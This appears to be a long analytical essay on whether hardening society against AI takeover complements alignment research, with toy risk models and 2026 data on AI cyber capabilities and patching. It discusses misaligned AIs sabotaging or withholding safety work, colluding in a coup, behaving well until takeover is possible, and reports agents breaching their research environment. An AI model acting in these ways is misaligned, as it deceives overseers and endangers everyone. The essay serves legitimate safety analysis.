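The dependence begins before superintelligence. In *Could a company overpower nations*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra compares it to police needing cars to catch criminals who have cars. Software developers already need AI to find and patch flaws as fast as other AI systems can discover them. Auditors may come to need AI to guard against fraud, and armies may need it to counter other armies' AI. If one company then pulled far ahead, Cotra writes, "We might be forced to rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude," since the company's own AI might be the only one capable of doing so.

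Buterin would rather harden society, or "armor the sheep", than hunt down the wolves, and Kokotajlo agrees that this is better where it is possible. But societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because they can't put everyone in body armour. Kokotajlo thinks superintelligence is a similar case, in which the most powerful AIs at any time have to be aligned, though it may not matter much if weaker ones aren't. He shares Buterin's worry about letting a single aligned AI win the race and rule, and would prefer countries to coordinate in governing the development of advanced AI.

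One possible way around this problem is to use AI that isn't an agent for the defensive work. Eric Drexler argues in *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, in his newsletter AI Prospects, that people can steer superintelligent-level capabilities through structured workflows, without autonomous agents that pursue their own agendas. If he is right, people could have trustworthy help with hardening before anyone knows how to align a superintelligent agent. The second view would then hold only in a weaker form, that hardening needs AI people can rely on for particular tasks. However, companies are building agents, and defences made without agents would have to keep up with them.

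Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, raises a more practical doubt in the thread, though he notes that he hasn't yet read Buterin's essay. He asks those who hope that defensive AI will always stay ahead of destructive AI why nobody has already built an AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, the delusions that some users have developed in long conversations with chatbots. He adds that even after Covid-19, governments didn't stop gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, let alone invest heavily in defences. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* raises a similar concern, that nobody will harden anything while so few decision-makers take the danger seriously. It also says that hardening has an advantage over alignment work at the leading laboratories, because it would protect people from a dangerous AI no matter who built it.

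Yudkowsky's doubt has little bearing on whether hardening and alignment are complements, because governments can neglect defences whether or not the leading AIs are aligned. The neglect may even be a reason to fund hardening, since the cheapest projects probably haven't been done yet. Schneier's example of AI-discovered software flaws also suggests that the record is not uniformly bad.

### Whether an aligned system could catch up

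Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies how fast AI might take off, defends Buterin in the thread. Kokotajlo had said that an aligned AI six months behind a misaligned superintelligence would probably lose. Davidson answers that large-scale physical infrastructure takes years to build, so a takeover that relied on it would also take years, and a six-month delay seems tolerable. If defences can hold that long, a world where only one laboratory solves alignment is much safer than people assume. This would also be a reason not to merge all the leading projects into one.

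How much this helps depends on the type of attack. A misaligned AI that needs an army of robots has to build factories first, and an aligned AI could use that time. But a pathogen copies itself and a cyberattack needs no factories, so slow construction would then hurt the defenders more, since they have to install filters and lamps in millions of buildings. MIRI expects that a superintelligence would choose small, fast-growing weapons, which is in effect a reply to Davidson, although MIRI wrote it before this exchange.

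Kokotajlo says he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier while AI was rapidly improving itself, and at least one of them had aligned its AI. But he guesses that the alignment tax, the extra time and money a company spends to make its AI aligned, would set a company back by more than three months, which would put an aligned AI too far behind to protect anyone. Cotra explains that when AI speeds up AI research, each month brings more progress than it used to, so the same delay leaves a company further behind in capability. She adds that a closer race leaves each company less slack for alignment and control.

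These are guesses, and they leave out a company that starts with a lead. A company five months ahead that lost four months to alignment work would still be in front. Kokotajlo's argument also implies that alignment research can make hardening more valuable in two ways. It can make aligned systems possible, and it can shorten the delay that alignment causes, so that more aligned systems are near the frontier when people need them for defence.

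Davidson also doubts that misaligned AIs could hold back defensive research without anyone noticing. OpenBrain's staff don't want to die, so they would want this research done. They could ask their AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for their own fifty. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI left out, this would be some evidence of misalignment, and the company could train the AI not to hold back. Davidson admits that a real company probably wouldn't go to this trouble. The test also wouldn't detect an AI withholding ideas that the experts couldn't come up with, which may be the ones that matter most against a superintelligence.

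Kokotajlo replies with an analogy. Many people would like OpenAI to do more to prevent a dangerous concentration of power. Outside experts could list the ten best steps, and quite possibly OpenAI is taking none of them. Yet people haven't agreed that the company has bad intentions, because it can point to other things it is doing and reasonable people disagree about priorities. In the same way, a misaligned AI could make a show of working on all kinds of defences except the ones that would stop it.

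Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the thread, objects to the analogy. He argues that OpenAI would probably change its behaviour under pressure from nearly all of civil society and the US government, whereas a few nonprofits would have little effect, and that a company's power over its own AI is more like the government's than the nonprofits'. Kokotajlo agrees that the situation would be different if everyone at OpenBrain wanted defences and distrusted the AI, but says he had imagined leaders who trusted it and a few worried junior employees.

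By this point the disagreement is about whether the people in charge would suspect their AI, and alignment research could affect that too. Eli Lifland, who also worked on *AI 2027*, suggests in the thread that being able to evaluate an AI's alignment may matter more in 2028 than being able to build an aligned AI of human-level ability. A company with a reliable test for hidden aims would know when to distrust its AI's advice on defence. Work on such a test would make hardening more valuable even if it did not itself produce an aligned system.

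### Whether misaligned systems would cooperate

Finnveden thinks that if several developers have misaligned AIs with different aims and nobody has an aligned one, trying to play the AIs off against each other would probably fail. The AIs would share an interest in overthrowing humanity and dividing the spoils, and they would be able to coordinate.

Davidson asks why AIs plotting a coup would side with each other and not with people. A single AI that accepted a human offer could report the others. People can also make credible promises through courts and contracts, whereas AIs plotting a coup are by definition breaking the law and lying. He compares them to revolutionaries who turn on one another once they have destroyed the rule of law.

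Finnveden is in favour of trying such deals but wouldn't rely on them. He thinks it less than 50% likely that people would credibly offer AIs a large share of all future resources, even if that would be enough to prevent a takeover. The AIs might not need to trust each other's promises if they could arrange to keep some bargaining power after the takeover. And once AIs were capable enough, people could no longer judge which of them was telling the truth about the others. Davidson grants that superintelligent AIs would eventually become competent at making deals and that people might not. But he points out that only a few people need to make the offer, and that a modest payment might satisfy an AI that has little use for more.

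*Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests how AIs could do without promises. Unlike people, they might inspect each other's minds to check for honesty, or jointly design a new AI to represent them both. Another page of the supplement, *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, concludes that somebody who can't get one AI to do good work is unlikely to succeed by adding more. No one has seen superintelligent systems bargain, so both sides are arguing from intuition. But if Finnveden is even roughly right, a variety of misaligned AIs gives little protection, and hardening needs at least one capable system that is aligned.

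Kokotajlo invited Buterin and Davidson to write a scenario in which their approach works. He predicted that they would struggle to explain who would build the defensive AI, because nobody could build it before 2028, and by then OpenBrain's AIs might be undermining anyone who tried. *Shanzson AI 2027 timeline* is one attempt at an alternative scenario. One reader replied that the story was somewhat plausible at first but implausible from early 2028, partly because it treated misaligned AIs as cartoon villains. This criticism doesn't rule out a more convincing scenario.

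### A model with three cases

The exchange suggests splitting the future into three cases. In the first, all the leading AI systems are aligned. In the second, some are aligned and some aren't. In the third, none are. Write s for the probability of the mixed case and n for the probability that none are aligned. Suppose that there is no takeover if all are aligned, and that a takeover is certain if none are. The risk of catastrophe is then

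p = s × d + n

where d is the chance that the defences fail in the mixed case. Suppose that hardening cuts this d from 0.8 to 0.4 and does nothing in the other two cases. Even 0.4 is a high chance of failure, but aligned systems would have real handicaps. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that a defensive AI has to obey the law while its opponent can hack servers and steal money, though the defender may have legal access to funds, staff and official help. A comment on Barak's *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* adds that it would take very strong evidence to show that aligned AIs could defend against every dangerous technology.

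The table follows hardening's benefit as alignment improves. All the numbers are invented.

| | Alignment is poor | Alignment is middling | Alignment is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| All leading systems aligned | 5% | 30% | 80% |
| Some aligned | 20% | 50% | 15% |
| None aligned | 75% | 20% | 5% |
| Risk without hardening | 91% | 60% | 17% |
| Risk with hardening | 83% | 40% | 11% |
| Risk that hardening prevents | 8 points | 20 points | 6 points |

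As alignment improves, the benefit of hardening rises from 8 points to 20 and then falls to 6. The benefit is small at first because there is usually no aligned system to use the defences, and small at the end because there is usually no misaligned system to defend against. The two efforts are therefore complements while alignment is poor and substitutes once it is good.

Hardening changes the value of alignment in the same way. Improving alignment from poor to middling lowers risk by 31 points without hardening and by 43 with it. Improving alignment from middling to good lowers risk by 43 points without hardening but by only 29 with it.

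In symbols, the survival probability is S = 1 − s(A) × d(H) − n(A), and its cross-derivative is

∂²S/∂A∂H = −s′(A) × d′(H)

Since d′ is negative, the cross-derivative has the same sign as s′. Alignment work and hardening are complements as long as more alignment work makes the mixed case more likely, and substitutes once it makes the mixed case less likely. The product model can't produce this reversal because its single probability of misalignment, m, always falls as alignment improves.

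MIRI's estimate of more than 90% is close to the first column. Someone who agrees with it should think that hardening has little value now but would become more valuable with progress on alignment. Someone who thinks that most leading systems will probably be aligned, as Barak's argument requires, is nearer the third column and should regard hardening and alignment as substitutes. Even in that case, hardening has some uses that the table leaves out. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that not everything depends on alignment, because rapid AI progress would bring many other challenges, including the misuse of aligned AI.

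The similarity in training methods that Demski points out makes the mixed case less likely. Suppose that each of three developers has a 50% chance of aligning its AI. If their results are independent, the chance that some succeed and others fail is 75%. If they all use the same method and it works either for everyone or for no one, the mixed case never happens and hardening is worth nothing.

The same numbers bear on Davidson's argument against merging the leading projects. A single project with a 50% chance of success has a 50% risk of catastrophe. With three independent projects, the risk is 72.5% without hardening, because there are more chances for one to go wrong, and 42.5% with it. Davidson's preference for several projects therefore makes sense only if the defences are good and the race between the projects does little damage. If competition lowered each project's chance of success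 from 50% to 40%, the risk with hardening would rise back to about 50%.

Kokotajlo would object that an aligned system helps little if it is far behind the frontier. Suppose hardening helps only when aligned systems are close to the frontier, which happens in half of the mixed cases. In the middle column, hardening then prevents 10 points of risk instead of 20. Suppose further research lowers the chance of a mixed case from 50% to 40% but also makes alignment easier, so that aligned systems are near the frontier in 80% of those cases. Hardening then prevents 12.8 points, so hardening and alignment are still complements even though mixed cases have become less likely.

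The most important assumption is that hardening achieves nothing when no leading system is aligned. Buterin would reject it, since air filters and ultraviolet lamps, once installed, work without help from a friendly AI. If hardening lowered the chance of a takeover from 100% to 90% when no leading system is aligned, it would prevent 15.5 points of risk with poor alignment and 22 with middling alignment, so hardening and alignment would still be complements over that range. But if it lowered the chance to 75%, it would prevent about 27 points with poor alignment and 25 with middling alignment, so they would be substitutes throughout. With these numbers, they switch from complements to substitutes when hardening lowers the chance by about 22 points, a little over half of what it achieves in the mixed case. Proponents of the first two views disagree about whether simple, physical defences could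 do that much against a superintelligence when no AI of comparable ability is on society's side.

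## The view that hardening buys time for alignment research

People who hold the third view accept that a capable enough misaligned AI might get past any defence, including air filters and ultraviolet lamps. But they argue that weaker systems will come first, and defences that stop them will give researchers longer to work on alignment before everyone's survival depends on it.

Hardening raises the defence threshold, so developers take longer to build a system that could defeat society's defences. Until they do, a misaligned AI might cause serious damage but couldn't take over, and people could find out what went wrong, retrain the system and try again. They could also use AI systems to do alignment research, and a higher threshold would let them use more capable systems before any could defeat the defences. In the product model, hardening lowered only d, the probability that the defences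 fail. Here it should also lower m, the probability of dangerous misalignment, by the time an AI crosses the threshold.

### The sweet spot

In *AI for AI Safety*, Carlsmith makes a detailed case for using this interval, relying on two terms from one of his earlier essays. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far, and its safety range extends up to the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. An AI can be safe because it lacks the motivation or the means to take over, and hardening extends the safety range by removing means of takeover. Without any progress on AI motivations, the safety range would end at roughly the defence threshold.

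Carlsmith then describes two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI systems help build more capable AI systems, which speed up the work further. In the safety loop, AI systems that people can already use safely help make the next, more capable ones safe. He wants the safety loop either to outpace the capability loop, by extending the safety range faster than the frontier advances, or to restrain it, by helping people see the danger and agree to slow down. He thinks that if AI sped up capabilities research while alignment research continued at a human pace, the frontier would probably soon leave the safety range, at least if alignment is hard and developers don't hold back for long.

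He considers automated alignment research, which is done largely by AI systems, the most important work in the safety loop. But AI systems could also do some of the hardening. His examples include proving mathematically that software is secure, watching for rogue AI activity, detecting attempts to manipulate people, and developing cheap, rapid tests for new diseases.

The "sweet spot" is the range of capability in which AI systems could radically improve safety work but, given people's countermeasures, have no realistic way to disempower humanity. It begins where AI becomes useful enough for this work and ends at the defence threshold, so hardening makes it longer. One strategy Carlsmith outlines is to reach the sweet spot, stay there as long as possible, and use AI labour to do a great deal of safety work.

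People who hold the second view would ask how anyone could use AI labour without an aligned AI. Carlsmith argues that an AI that can't take over doesn't have to be fully aligned to be safe to use. Others reject this. Carlsmith quotes Leahy and colleagues, who see an "ordering error" in relying on AI for alignment before achieving alignment. He understands MIRI's leaders to think that people would first have to enhance human intelligence. Carlsmith himself thinks it would be foolish to give up on AI labour without seriously trying to use it.

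Hardening delays the end of the sweet spot, but people could also make it start earlier. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) recommends speeding up AI applications that reduce risk, including automated alignment research. People could collect examples of good research to train AI on, design benchmarks, and persuade those who control computing power to set some aside. The gain might be only weeks or months for some applications, but even that could let a protective capability arrive before the dangerous one it counters. If AI would otherwise become useful for alignment research six months before crossing the threshold, making it useful two months earlier would lengthen the sweet spot by a third.

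Carlsmith isn't sure that people will benefit from a sweet spot, in which AIs can transform safety work but can't yet take over. Any AI able to do the first might already be able to do the second. The sweet spot might also go by too quickly to matter, or people might fail to get useful safety work out of the AIs. A comment on MIRI's argument raises the more hopeful possibility that AIs about as good as people at broad skills, such as software engineering and computer security, will exist for several years before vastly superhuman ones, which would then arrive in a very different world.

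### Converting a higher threshold into time

The time that hardening buys depends on how fast capability grows. Suppose people measure capability by the length of the tasks an AI can complete, and count each doubling of that length as one step. If hardening raises the threshold by g doublings and each doubling takes a time D, then

extra time = g × D

If capability doubles every four months, hardening that doubles the threshold gains four months. In a takeoff where capability doubles every two weeks, the same hardening gains two weeks. To gain a year, hardening would have to raise the threshold by a factor of 8 (three doublings) at the slower pace and by a factor of about 67 million (26 doublings) at the faster one.

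Progress may also accelerate. If the first doubling above the old threshold takes four months and each later one takes half as long as the last, three doublings take seven months, and any number takes less than eight. In that kind of takeoff, even very large improvements in defence soon stop adding useful amounts of time.

Nobody knows how many doublings of delay a given defence provides, and the number depends on the other defences. Suppose a misaligned AI could take over with a pathogen after five more doublings or by hacking after seven. Better computer security alone would not delay a takeover, because the AI could still use a pathogen after five. Better biological defences alone would delay it by up to two doublings, after which the AI could take over by hacking.

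Using some AI labour for defence could lengthen the interval. Suppose AI systems raise the threshold by half a doubling in the time the frontier takes to rise by a full doubling. The frontier then closes the gap at half speed, so a head start of one doubling lasts eight months instead of four. If the threshold rose as fast as the frontier, the frontier would never reach it. Alignment research would make it safer to give AI systems this work, which is another way for alignment and hardening to be complements.

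Slowing AI development is a more direct way to gain time. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes a leading developer "burning a lead", which means slowing down to work on safety without falling behind its rivals. This gains only as much time as the lead. Hardening gives every developer more time without requiring any of them to slow down. The two approaches also reinforce each other. If governments slowed a takeoff from two-week to four-month doublings, each doubling of the threshold would gain about nine times as much time.

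### When extra time makes alignment work more valuable

Let A now be the amount of alignment effort per year, and T the number of years before AI crosses the threshold. The total amount of research is A × T. If each unit of research removes the same fraction of the remaining risk, then

m = m0 × exp(−k × A × T)

where m0 is the probability of dangerous misalignment without any of this research, and k measures how much each unit achieves. Hardening increases T. To keep the model simple, assume that a misaligned AI can't take over below the threshold and always succeeds above it, so the risk of catastrophe equals m.

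The table gives the benefit of hardening that lengthens T from one year to two, with m0 at 50%. All the numbers are invented.

| Alignment effort per year (k × A) | Risk with one year | Risk with two years | Risk that the extra year prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40.9% | 33.5% | 7.4 points |
| 0.4 | 33.5% | 22.5% | 11.0 points |
| 0.8 | 22.5% | 10.1% | 12.4 points |
| 1.6 | 10.1% | 2.0% | 8.1 points |

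When the alignment effort is small, doubling it makes the extra year gained from hardening more valuable, because a larger field gets more research done in that year. But a larger field also gets more done in the first year, which leaves less risk for the extra year to remove. Once the effort is large, this second effect outweighs the first, and further growth reduces the value of the extra year.

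Calculus gives the exact turning point for small changes. The survival probability is S = 1 − m, so the marginal value of time is

∂S/∂T = m0 × k × A × exp(−k × A × T)

Differentiating again, this time with respect to A, gives

∂²S/∂A∂T = m0 × k × exp(−k × A × T) × (1 − k × A × T)

Everything in front of the last bracket is positive, so A and T are complements while k × A × T is below 1 and substitutes once it is above 1. The same is true of alignment and hardening, since hardening increases T. In this model, the two efforts are therefore complements until alignment research has removed about 63% of the original risk, m0, which in the example means lowering m from 50% to about 18%.

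If nobody does alignment research, A is zero and extra time is worth nothing. Extra time is also worth little if k is close to zero, which is roughly how MIRI's leaders see current methods. Someone who agrees with them should regard alignment and hardening as complements but expect little from either until researchers find better methods.

Hardening may also lower d, the chance that an AI above the threshold succeeds, as in the product model. The risk is then m × d, and the two efforts are complements only if the percentage increase in T, multiplied by (1 − k × A × T), exceeds the percentage fall in d. For example, if a little more hardening would lengthen T by 2% and lower d by 1%, they are complements only while k × A × T is below one half. If more of hardening's effect comes from stopping superhuman attackers, as Buterin hopes, it becomes a substitute for alignment at a lower value of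 k × A × T.

### Why late time may be worth more

The model so far treats every month of research as equally productive. If AI systems do more and more of the work, the last months before the threshold may produce far more research than the first. Suppose AI doubles the output of alignment research every four months. If the first four months yield 1 unit, the first year yields 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 units, and the following four months yield 8. If capability also doubles every four months, raising the threshold by one doubling adds those four months, and so adds more research than the whole previous year produced.

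If these units replace A × T in the model, with m0 at 50% and k at 0.1, each unit removes about a tenth of the remaining risk. The extra four months then cut the risk from about 25% to about 11%. If output had stayed at 1 unit per period, they would have cut it only from 37% to 33.5%. The turning point, after which the two efforts become substitutes, comes at 10 units of research. Reaching it takes between 12 and 16 months if output doubles each period and 40 months if output stays constant.

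Larsen, Wasil and Jimenez call this late period "end time". They think a year of alignment research with AI assistants could plausibly be 5 to 10 times as valuable as a year of research when they wrote. There would also be more researchers by then, and they would know more about how the dangerous systems work. The essay recommends outreach to AI companies and tests for dangerous behaviour, and doesn't discuss hardening. But hardening also buys end time, because the months it adds come just before AI crosses the threshold.

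### What the compounding assumes

The example assumes that AI labour is trustworthy, that people direct it at alignment, and that neither experiments nor human judgement limits it. An AI that wants power has a reason to sabotage safety work in particular, so its output could grow without lowering m.

Honest AI systems could also mislead people. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps judge whether the next one is pursuing a hidden aim. They argue that even if no agent sabotages the work, the result could be a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment. Training agents to win human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. Agents that share weights and training data may also make the same mistake in many studies, so ten studies that agree might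 be little better evidence than one. People would then believe that m had fallen when it hadn't. Anthropic has early results on automating alignment research, but its *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* also calls measuring the success of that research "enormously challenging".

Even trustworthy AI systems help only if someone gives them the right work. In a comment on *Short timelines don't devalue long horizon research*, Nikola Jurkovic points out that people can leave a research direction for AI agents to finish only if the agents actually pursue it. This is why Forethought wants to win over the people who allocate computing power before AI can do most of the research.

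Human judgement could be a tighter limit. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* contrasts two ways human and AI work might combine. In the additive model, AI labour adds to human labour. A unit of human research done in advance would raise the 16-month total in the compounding example from 15 units to 16, so alignment work today would hardly matter. In the multiplicative model, people increasingly supervise AI researchers, and can get more research out of them the better they understand the subject themselves.

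Suppose people can check only 3 units of research every four months. The first year then yields 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 units, and the four months added by hardening yield only 3. If earlier alignment work had doubled the amount people could check, those added months would have yielded 6. This makes hardening and early alignment work more like complements. One commenter expects better methods for overseeing AI to do more to remove this limit than greater knowledge of any one research problem.

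Byrnes, in *"Endgame Safety" for AGI*, warns against leaving too much alignment work until the end. Ten times as many researchers usually can't finish a project ten times as fast. Conceptual research may take years, and so may getting others to accept its results. Researchers also need time to build and test their tools. If he is right, AI labour will increase output in the last months by less than the example suggests. But lost time would also be hard to make up with more labour, which is a reason to value the time that hardening buys.

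### Whether there is a single safety range

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubts that the safety range is a sound concept. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, he accepts a single scale of capability as a simplification. But he argues that the most capable AI a company could deploy safely if it did everything right may be very different from the most capable one it could deploy safely with its real staff and their mistakes. He adds that developers have different ranges and frontiers, and that humanity's survival depends on all of them. He also thinks it is probably false that the range and the frontier are mostly independent, or that most interventions affect only one of them.

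Carlsmith replies that he had already acknowledged many of these complications and deliberately chose a simple framework. The defence threshold avoids some of them because it describes society's defences rather than one company's competence. But T still ends when the first misaligned AI crosses the threshold, so a careful developer may have only as much time as its least careful rival allows.

The time-buying model measures capability on a single scale, which is a bigger problem than Wentworth's comment suggests. An AI could be good enough at virology to defeat society's defences while it was still poor at alignment research, leaving no interval in which AI could safely do that research. Hardening against pathogens might create such an interval, but general progress in AI might not.

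### Capabilities research in the same interval

Developers would also use the interval to make AI more capable. The conversion from threshold to time already accounts for this faster progress, but the amount of alignment research done also depends on how much AI speeds up alignment research. Suppose AI makes alignment research a times faster and capabilities research c times faster, so that capability reaches the threshold in 1/c of the time. The amount of alignment research done before the threshold is then multiplied by a/c. If alignment research goes twice as fast and capabilities research ten times as fast, only a fifth as much alignment research gets done in the interval as would without AI help.

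There are reasons to expect c to be larger than a. Bowkis and colleagues point out that capabilities researchers can train a model, measure its performance, change the training and repeat, but alignment researchers can't directly measure what they care about. A comment on *Can we safely automate alignment research* adds that companies can ultimately check their progress on capabilities against revenue, while alignment depends on human judgement that may be wrong. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will become ten times faster before safety research does, though its author spent only about a week on the question and stresses that the forecast is uncertain.

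The ratio a/c also depends on people's choices. Companies could give safety researchers early access to their best systems, and Forethought's preparations could make those systems useful for alignment sooner. Alignment and hardening can still be complements when the ratio is low, because total alignment research stays small. But each doubling of the threshold then adds less safety.

### Problems that appear only above the threshold

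An AI that wants power but can't get it has good reason to behave well, so its behaviour is weak evidence of how it would act if it could get power. Bowkis and colleagues explain that researchers can't test an advanced AI by putting it in a position to do serious harm. They have to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and judge how far the results apply. In most fields, later work exposes mistaken judgements, but here a mistake could lead a company to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone noticed. More capable systems may also become misaligned in new ways, for instance by manipulating their own training.

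Hardening helps with part of this problem. If a type of misalignment first appears at a certain level of capability, raising the takeover threshold above that level lets researchers study it in systems that can't yet take over. But some AIs might misbehave only when they have a real chance of taking over, and that chance comes only above the threshold, however high it is.

Suppose 20 of the original 50 percentage points of risk come from misalignment that researchers can't study below the threshold. Research in the interval can then remove at most 30 points, and every benefit in the earlier table shrinks by 40%. The turning point stays at k × A × T = 1, because it depends only on the part of the risk that research can reduce.

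Carlsmith expects that people who build superintelligent agents will eventually have to leave the sweet spot and enter what he calls the "spicy zone", where AIs could disempower humanity and people rely on them to choose not to. The danger there is greater if a single AI could take over easily in many different ways than if many AIs would have to cooperate on one difficult plan. Hardening could therefore still help in the spicy zone, through the kind of deterrence Buterin hopes for.

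## Whether hardening buys enough time, and whether alignment research can use it

The time-buying view holds only if hardening raises the defence threshold enough to matter at the speed AI is improving, and researchers turn the extra months into better alignment. Nobody has directly measured the effect of hardening on alignment progress, but there is now evidence on each condition separately.

### How fast the threshold would have to rise

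METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's capability by its 50% time horizon, which is the time a human expert needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models on a new set of tasks and put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. A correction in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to a fifth.

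The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does something similar for hacking. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. In May it published *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which adds that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went well beyond both trends. AISI couldn't tell whether this was the start of a faster trend.

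Suppose an expert would need 10 hours to break into a network. To gain a year, defences would have to raise that to 28 hours at the rate in AISI's older estimate, or 59 hours at the rate in its newer one. The table gives the same calculation for each trend.

| Measured trend | Doubling time | Rise in the threshold that buys a year |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber tasks, estimate of November 2025 | 8 months | 2.8-fold |
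| METR, software tasks since 2019 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| AISI, cyber tasks, estimate of February 2026 | 4.7 months | 5.9-fold |
| METR, software tasks since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold |

The calculation assumes that a defence can be measured in hours of expert work, which nobody has shown for society as a whole. As METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) acknowledges, all the tasks in the original time-horizon measure involved software engineering or research, so it may be a poor guide to how fast AI is improving at biology or persuasion. The measure is also running out of hard tasks. On its tracker of new results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR treats any value above 16 hours as unreliable.

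AISI's most realistic tests are simulated multi-step attacks. Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 attempts and a 7-step attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI cautioning that such results don't show how a model would do against a company actively defending itself. Performance against an active defender is close to the quantity the time-buying model requires.

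### How long restricted access lasts

A developer can give defenders a head start by letting them use a capable model before anyone else. In April 2026, when Anthropic (2026) judged that Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, it shared the model through Project Glasswing with a group that included Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and didn't release it to the public. OpenAI has a similar programme, Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) announced two further tiers of access for approved defenders. In November, OpenAI limited a specialised model to selected Daybreak customers, according to Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber*.

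The head start ends when attackers can get an equally good model elsewhere. One likely source is open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. In cyber test results published in July, AISI found that an open-weight model trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025. If the length of cyber tasks that the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, a lag of 4 to 7 months means that freely available models can complete tasks between a third and a little over half as long.

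If that lag holds, an open-weight model should match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. It may take longer, because Mythos Preview jumped above the trend. Closed models could end the head start sooner, because Anthropic expected in May that many other companies would soon have equally capable models.

However, the lag measures only how long restricted access protects society from people who use AI to attack. There is no such lag for a misaligned AI at the frontier, and limiting access to approved customers does not contain it. In July, a group of OpenAI's own agents broke out of the company's research infrastructure and into another company's production systems. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026), they chained together several weaknesses, including previously unknown flaws and credentials that had leaked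 online. Restricted access helps against such a system only indirectly, by letting defenders fix flaws before the next model arrives.

### How fast people fix what AI finds

The best public record of this comes from Anthropic's scans of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted the company's count in May, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated the count.

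| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |
| Reported without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, but the backlog of unpatched flaws tripled. Over those five months, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, maintainers would need nearly four years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported no more flaws. The figures in both columns are rough. The November count covers all of Anthropic's models, and Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company had just removed many duplicates from its totals. Some of the flaws it reported without outside review may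 be false alarms.

In May, Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) gave three reasons for the low number of patches. It was still early in the 90 days that maintainers usually get before a flaw becomes public, some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and the system was overloaded. The November figures weaken the first reason. Even if all 629 patches had fixed flaws reported by 22 May, more than 950 others reported by then would still have had no known patch over five months later, minus any duplicates and false alarms. Anthropic also said that serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, but that average can only include flaws that have already been patched.

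Reviewing and patching flaws now takes longer than finding them. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the candidate flaws they reviewed, but by November they had reviewed only 6,376 of almost 38,000. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches. The lead developer of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, said security reports had doubled in a year, according to the Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits*.

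OpenAI's experience with Linux was similar. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes how, in mid-October, the company pointed an unreleased model at the kernel, the core of the operating system, which runs on Android phones and most cloud servers. Within 12 hours, AI agents had flagged 2,308 possible flaws, and other agents could reproduce 1,724 of them. The run ended with 948 distinct flaws that would each let an ordinary user take complete control of a machine, at a cost of $1,279 apiece. When the analysis finished after ten days, maintainers had patched 61 of them, or 6%. Another 43 had patches waiting to go in and 299 were under public discussion, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). The model wrote a patch for every flaw, but OpenAI's researchers check each patch before sending it and the maintainers then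 decide whether to accept it, so the headline of Fadilpašić (2026), *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*, is misleading.

Ten days is too short to judge the Linux maintainers, who were quick by most standards. OpenAI has published much less about the repair of flaws found by its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, whose full cyber abilities it also restricted. During testing, Astra found two previously unknown flaws and used both in a single attack. OpenAI said it was still disclosing them to the maintainers.

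Companies can patch their own code much faster than open-source maintainers patch theirs. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Businesses using Claude Security, an Anthropic product based on a weaker model, patched over 2,100 flaws in their own code within three weeks, more than three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched in Anthropic's entire count. Open-source patching is slow because few people maintain the software that everyone shares, and money could change that. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) initiative pays for security engineers to sort through the findings before maintainers see them. When it expanded Project Glasswing, Anthropic said it would move its own support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the patches installed.

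### What the backlog means for the threshold

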